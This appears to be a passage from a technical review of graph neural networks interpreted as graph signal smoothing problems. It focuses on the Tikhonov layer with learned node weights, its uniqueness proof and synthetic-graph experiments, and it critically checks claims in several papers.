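The matrix L + qI multiplies the component at frequency λ by λ + q, and its inverse divides by the same amount. The solution is therefore a graph filter with the response

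g(λ) = q/(q + λ)

This filter is low-pass for every q. On the three-node path with q = 1, the gains are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the filter turns the signal (1, 0, 0) into (0.58, 0.24, 0.08). With q = 0.1, the gains at the two higher frequencies fall to 0.09 and 0.05.

The solution matrix also shows how much each node contributed to each output, which a filter curve cannot show. *Graph Tikhonov Regularization and Interpolation via Random Spanning Forests* (Pilavcı, Amblard and colleagues, 2020) reviews a result that interprets the matrix's entries as probabilities when the unnormalized Laplacian D − A replaces L. If we cut the graph at random into trees and choose one node of each tree as its root, the entry for nodes i and j is the probability that i belongs to a tree rooted at j. With q = 1, the path has eight equally likely combinations of cuts and roots. The left node's tree is rooted at the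 left node in five of them, at the middle node in two and at the right node in one. The left node's output is therefore 5/8 of its own value, plus 1/4 of the middle value and 1/8 of the right value.

### Existing networks as smoothing problems

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, use this problem to interpret existing networks. The fit is exact for PPNP, which APPNP approximates. PPNP has the response q/(q + λ̃) with q = α/(1 − α), so at the common setting α = 0.1, closeness to the input counts one ninth as much as smoothness.

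The interpretation of GCN is much looser. Ma and colleagues treat its aggregation as one step of gradient descent on the same problem, starting from z = x. The closeness term has zero gradient there, so the step only smooths. For every q, some step size gives exactly Sx, so the interpretation does not determine how GCN balances closeness against smoothness. The step can also increase the quantity it is meant to reduce. With q = 1, the ideal gain at frequency 1.5 is 0.4, but GCN's is −0.5, which raises that quantity from 1.5 to about 2.6 for a component of length 1.

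Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework*, fit more networks into a broader version of the problem, with similar gaps. Their result for GCN applies to SGC instead, because they derive it by "ignoring the non-linear transformation". They also include DAGNN, which sums the results of successive aggregation steps using learned weights. The smoothing problem has only one adjustable number and produces weights that shrink by the same factor at every step, so a network that learns to weight later steps more heavily than earlier ones doesn't solve a problem of this form.

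Zhu and colleagues also designed two new networks from their framework. They describe one of them, GNN-HF, as having a high-pass kernel, but this refers to the term that compares output with input. The response of the whole propagation step is

(1 + βλ̃)/(1 + (β + 1/α − 1)λ̃)

which never rises with frequency. With β = 1 and α = 0.1, the gains at frequencies 0, 1 and 1.5 are 1, 0.18 and 0.16. GNN-HF keeps more of the high frequencies than PPNP does, but it is still low-pass. One advantage of a stated problem is that a reader can solve it and check such a label.

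The explicit objective from which a network is derived need not favour smoothness. Di Giovanni and colleagues derived their residual layers by following the gradient of an energy, and these layers can sharpen features as well as smooth them.

### The Tikhonov layer

Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, make both terms of the smoothing problem learnable. Each node gets its own weight q_i, and a learned polynomial p(L) replaces L. The layer returns the z that minimizes

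Σ q_i (x_i − z_i)² + zᵀp(L)z

With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix Q, the solution is z = Rx, where

R = (p(L) + Q)^(-1) Q

The explanation consists of the polynomial p and the node weights. In the experiments, p has degree 5, and its values must lie between 0 and 1. It sets a penalty for each frequency, so a rising p suppresses high frequencies, the opposite of a rising filter curve. The layer keeps a node's value if its weight is large and replaces it with one that suits the node's surroundings if its weight is small. For example, if p(λ) is λ/2 on the path, and the end nodes have very large weights and the middle node a very small one, the signal (1, 5, 0) becomes roughly (1, 0.71, 0), because the layer replaces the middle node's 5 with a value computed from its neighbours.

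Small weights also let information travel further. On a very long path with p(λ) = λ/2 and equal weights of 0.5, a node's contribution shrinks to 27% with each hop. With weights of 0.005, it shrinks only to 87%. A single layer can therefore connect distant nodes, and the network uses only one. The network then applies a nonlinearity, a pooling step that combines all the nodes, and a small ordinary network that makes the prediction. A separate graph neural network, the Q-network, computes the node weights from the graph and its features.

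If all the weights equal q, the layer is a graph filter with gain q/(q + p(λ)). Tremblay and colleagues prove that such filters can approximate any continuous response with gains strictly between 0 and 1 as closely as desired. This excludes responses that change sign, such as 1 − λ, although they say it matches the expressivity of polynomial spectral networks. The weights W can reverse the sign of all the gains together, but not of only some of them.

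If the weights differ on a connected graph, R is not a graph filter. For example, with p(λ) = λ/2 and weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on the path, the layer turns the eigenvector at frequency 1 into a signal with components 0.16, 0.62 and 0.05 at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. The layer has added frequencies 0 and 2 without a nonlinearity, as the node-wise filters in the Austen experiment did. So p is not the layer's frequency response, and a reader also needs the node weights to work out what the layer does.

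Learning the node weights differs in this respect from learning how to solve the smoothing problem. *Unrolling a Graph-Laplacian Denoiser Realizes Only Compositions of Polynomial Graph Filters* (2026) considers networks that run a fixed number of solver steps and learn each step's coefficients. These networks remain compositions of polynomial filters unless learning changes the underlying smoothing operation.

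### Why R determines p and Q

Tremblay and colleagues prove that two different explanations cannot give the same matrix R, apart from a common scale. The proof starts from the inverse

R^(-1) = Q^(-1) p(L) + I

Suppose two pairs, p₁ with Q₁ and p₂ with Q₂, give the same R. Then Q₁^(-1)p₁(L) = Q₂^(-1)p₂(L), so p₂(L) = Δp₁(L), where Δ = Q₂Q₁^(-1) is diagonal. Since p₁(L) is invertible, Δ equals p₂(L)p₁(L)^(-1), which commutes with L because both factors do. But a diagonal matrix commutes with L only if its entries are equal at the two ends of every edge. On a connected graph, this makes all the entries of Δ equal to one number α, so Q₂ = αQ₁ and p₂(L) = αp₁(L). Nearly the same argument shows that R is a filter only if all the node weights are equal.

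The common scale affects how to interpret the weights. For example, p = λ/2 with weights of 10 gives the same R as p = λ/200 with weights of 0.1. A weight far above 1 always means that the node keeps its own value, because p cannot exceed 1, but a small weight can be interpreted only by comparing it with p.

As with a filter curve, R fixes p only at the graph's eigenvalues, but six distinct ones are enough for degree 5.

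### Tests on generated graphs

All five tasks use generated graphs, although the paper's abstract refers to standard benchmarks. In Colors-3, the network counts green nodes. In the clique task, each graph contains two cliques (groups in which every node is linked to every other) joined by a path, and the network decides whether the cliques are at least four hops apart. In the triangle task, it decides whether a graph contains exactly one triangle or none. In the diameter task, it predicts the largest distance between any two nodes. The table gives results for these four tasks, from five runs each. The paper selects the run with the best validation loss and plots its explanation.

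| Task | Average | Selected run | Earlier networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors-3, accuracy | 100% | 100% | |
| Clique distance, accuracy | 99.9% | 100% | GIN 97% |
| Triangles, accuracy | 95% | 99.4% | GAT 94%, transformer 100% |
| Diameter, average error | 1.20 | 1.17 | Deep graph network about 1.6, transformer 1.05 |

The layer is evidently accurate enough to be worth explaining, though its average score on triangles is only about one point above GAT's, a much smaller lead than in the selected run.

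Several explanations fit the tasks well. In the clique task, p rises with frequency, nodes on the connecting path have small weights, and clique nodes have larger ones. Tremblay and colleagues infer that the cliques act as anchors and that the network measures the path's length as their signal spreads along it. In the diameter task, peripheral nodes have large weights and interior nodes have small ones.

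In Colors-3, every weight is at least 10, so the layer hardly uses the graph, which suits a task about counting colours. The plot also shows higher weights on the green nodes, up to a million or more. These higher weights have little effect on the layer's output, though the logarithmic scale makes them stand out, because even at a node with a weight of 10, the output differs from the input by at most a tenth of the signal's length. Other runs gave every node a very large weight, without always favouring the green ones, and were just as accurate.

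### The block-model task and a curve that stayed in place

The fifth task is the best test of the explanation, because the experimenters controlled where the useful information was. Each graph has 100 nodes in two equal communities, with about ten edges per node. In one class, nodes link more often within their community, and their features also carry information about which community they belong to. In the other class, random rewiring removes the communities and the features are noise. In very large graphs, recovering the communities better than chance is possible only if s² + f² > 1, where s is the strength of the signal in the edges and f is its strength in the features.

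Tremblay and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 graphs for each combination of s and f. Accuracy was generally high above the threshold and near chance below it, though the networks had some difficulty when only the edges were informative and s was just above 1. The median node weight rose gradually from small, when the edges carried most of the signal, to large, when the features did. The training labels did not indicate whether to use the edges or the features, so this is good evidence that the weights reflect what the network relies on.

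The polynomial contributed almost nothing to this explanation. It started near λ/2 and ended there for every combination of s and f. It may have stayed there because that curve suits the task, or because the curve's shape made little difference. Starting from a flat polynomial would distinguish the two. It would also help to replace p in a trained network with a flat curve, keep the node weights, and count how many predictions change. Until then, the task supports the node weights as an explanation but provides little evidence about the filter curve.

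Ma and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea on real graphs. Their network ADA-UGNN learns how strongly to smooth each node, so a high value corresponds roughly to a small q_i. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the learned strengths correlated with the share of a node's neighbours that had the same label. The design probably accounts for part of this correlation, because ADA-UGNN computes each strength from the variance of the class scores around a node, which already measures disagreement between neighbours. The network also did better than APPNP on nodes with mixed neighbourhoods. On a graph of computer scientists, it classified 51.8% of these nodes correctly, against 43.9% for APPNP, and the two were equally accurate on the rest.

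### Opposite explanations for the same task

With other hyperparameters, the triangle networks gave the reverse explanation. The corners of the triangle had smaller weights than the other nodes, instead of larger ones as in the main result, and the average accuracy was again 95%. For this second network, Tremblay and colleagues fixed the polynomial near λ/2 instead of learning it, and changed the pooling and the number of channels. They regard both explanations as equally valid.

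The uniqueness theorem allows this, because two networks can perform the same task with different matrices. More basically, the theorem offers little protection here because every node in the clique and triangle tasks has the feature 1. The rest of the network therefore receives only R's effect on the signal (1, 1, …, 1), and very different explanations can produce the same effect. On the three-node path, both of these pairs turn (1, 1, 1) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

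| p(λ) | Frequencies with the larger penalty | Left weight | Middle weight | Right weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.3λ | High | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 − 0.3λ | Low | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.81 |

Under one explanation, the network appears to exploit similarity between neighbours and rely least on the middle node's own feature, while under the other it appears to exploit differences and rely most on that feature. Yet every later step receives exactly the same numbers in both cases. The matrices differ, and testing their responses to other signals would show this, but the task includes no other signals.

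On the diameter task, a version with a deeper Q-network and different pooling reduced the average error from 1.20 to 1.12, and its selected run matched the transformer's 1.05. However, Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that its polynomial, which penalizes low and high frequencies about equally, is harder to understand than the less accurate version's.

The published explanations for the diameter task also describe R more exactly than the network computed it. The layer avoids inverting a large matrix by solving for z with the conjugate gradient method, which improves an estimate step by step. The solver always stopped at its limit of 50 steps. Its estimate may still have been close, because the required precision was extreme, but the best results came with the largest number of steps, which suggests that the remaining error mattered. The step sizes also depend on the signal, so stopping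 early makes the map not strictly linear, contrary to a remark in the paper.

### What the Q-network hides

The explanation shows the node weights but not how the Q-network computed them. The Q-network in the main result for triangles has 20 layers. If the node weights pick out the corners of a triangle, the Q-network has already detected the triangle before the Tikhonov layer runs.

In the worst case, the weights could encode the answer, as in the self-explaining networks that Azzolin and colleagues attacked. Suppose p is at least 0.1 everywhere, and the Q-network gives every node a weight of 100 if the graph contains a triangle and 0.001 if it doesn't. The layer then passes at least 99% of every frequency component for one class and less than 1% for the other, so the average output reveals the class. On each graph, the layer is an exact filter that p and Q describe perfectly, but they explain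 nothing about triangles. Tremblay and colleagues concede that the Q-network may learn such codes. Their proof guarantees only that changing Q changes R.

The Q-network also receives the node features, so changing a feature can change R. An explanation computed for one input therefore has the same limitation as a frozen attention matrix.

### A learned filter with nothing around it

In *Data-Driven Graph Filters via Adaptive Spectral Shaping*, the filter is the whole model, so its curve is a complete description. The response is a sum of up to three components in the main experiments, each of the form

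a_k b(λ) exp(−γ_k(λ − μ_k)²)

A small neural network learns the base curve b(λ), which all the components share. Each component multiplies it by a bell curve with its own centre μ_k, width (set by γ_k) and height a_k. The planted filters described earlier had one, two or three peaks, on graphs of 32 nodes. In the published plots, the learned curves follow the true ones and the components line up with the true peaks. The paper reports lower errors than for wavelet filters with a fixed shape, but gives no figures for this comparison.

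The centres and widths that the paper treats as the explanation are not unique. A bell curve centred at 1 with γ = 5 and a flat base gives the same filter, up to its height, as one with the same γ centred at 0.5 and the base e^(5λ), because the rising base moves the peak from 0.5 to 1. A penalty for rough base curves may discourage such solutions, but a centre alone still doesn't locate a peak. The peak can be read from the complete curve, at least at the frequencies that the training graph contains.

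The paper also tests whether a base curve learned on one graph can help on another, by freezing the base curve and adjusting only the bell curves. It defines improvement as the fraction by which this adjustment reduces the error. The text reports consistent gains, but the averages in the results table run from −0.060 to −0.073, which would mean the error grew by 6% to 7%. The signs are probably reversed, because an arrow in the table marks lower values as better. Even with the signs corrected, the error fell by only 6% to 7%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it drops sharply with very little data.
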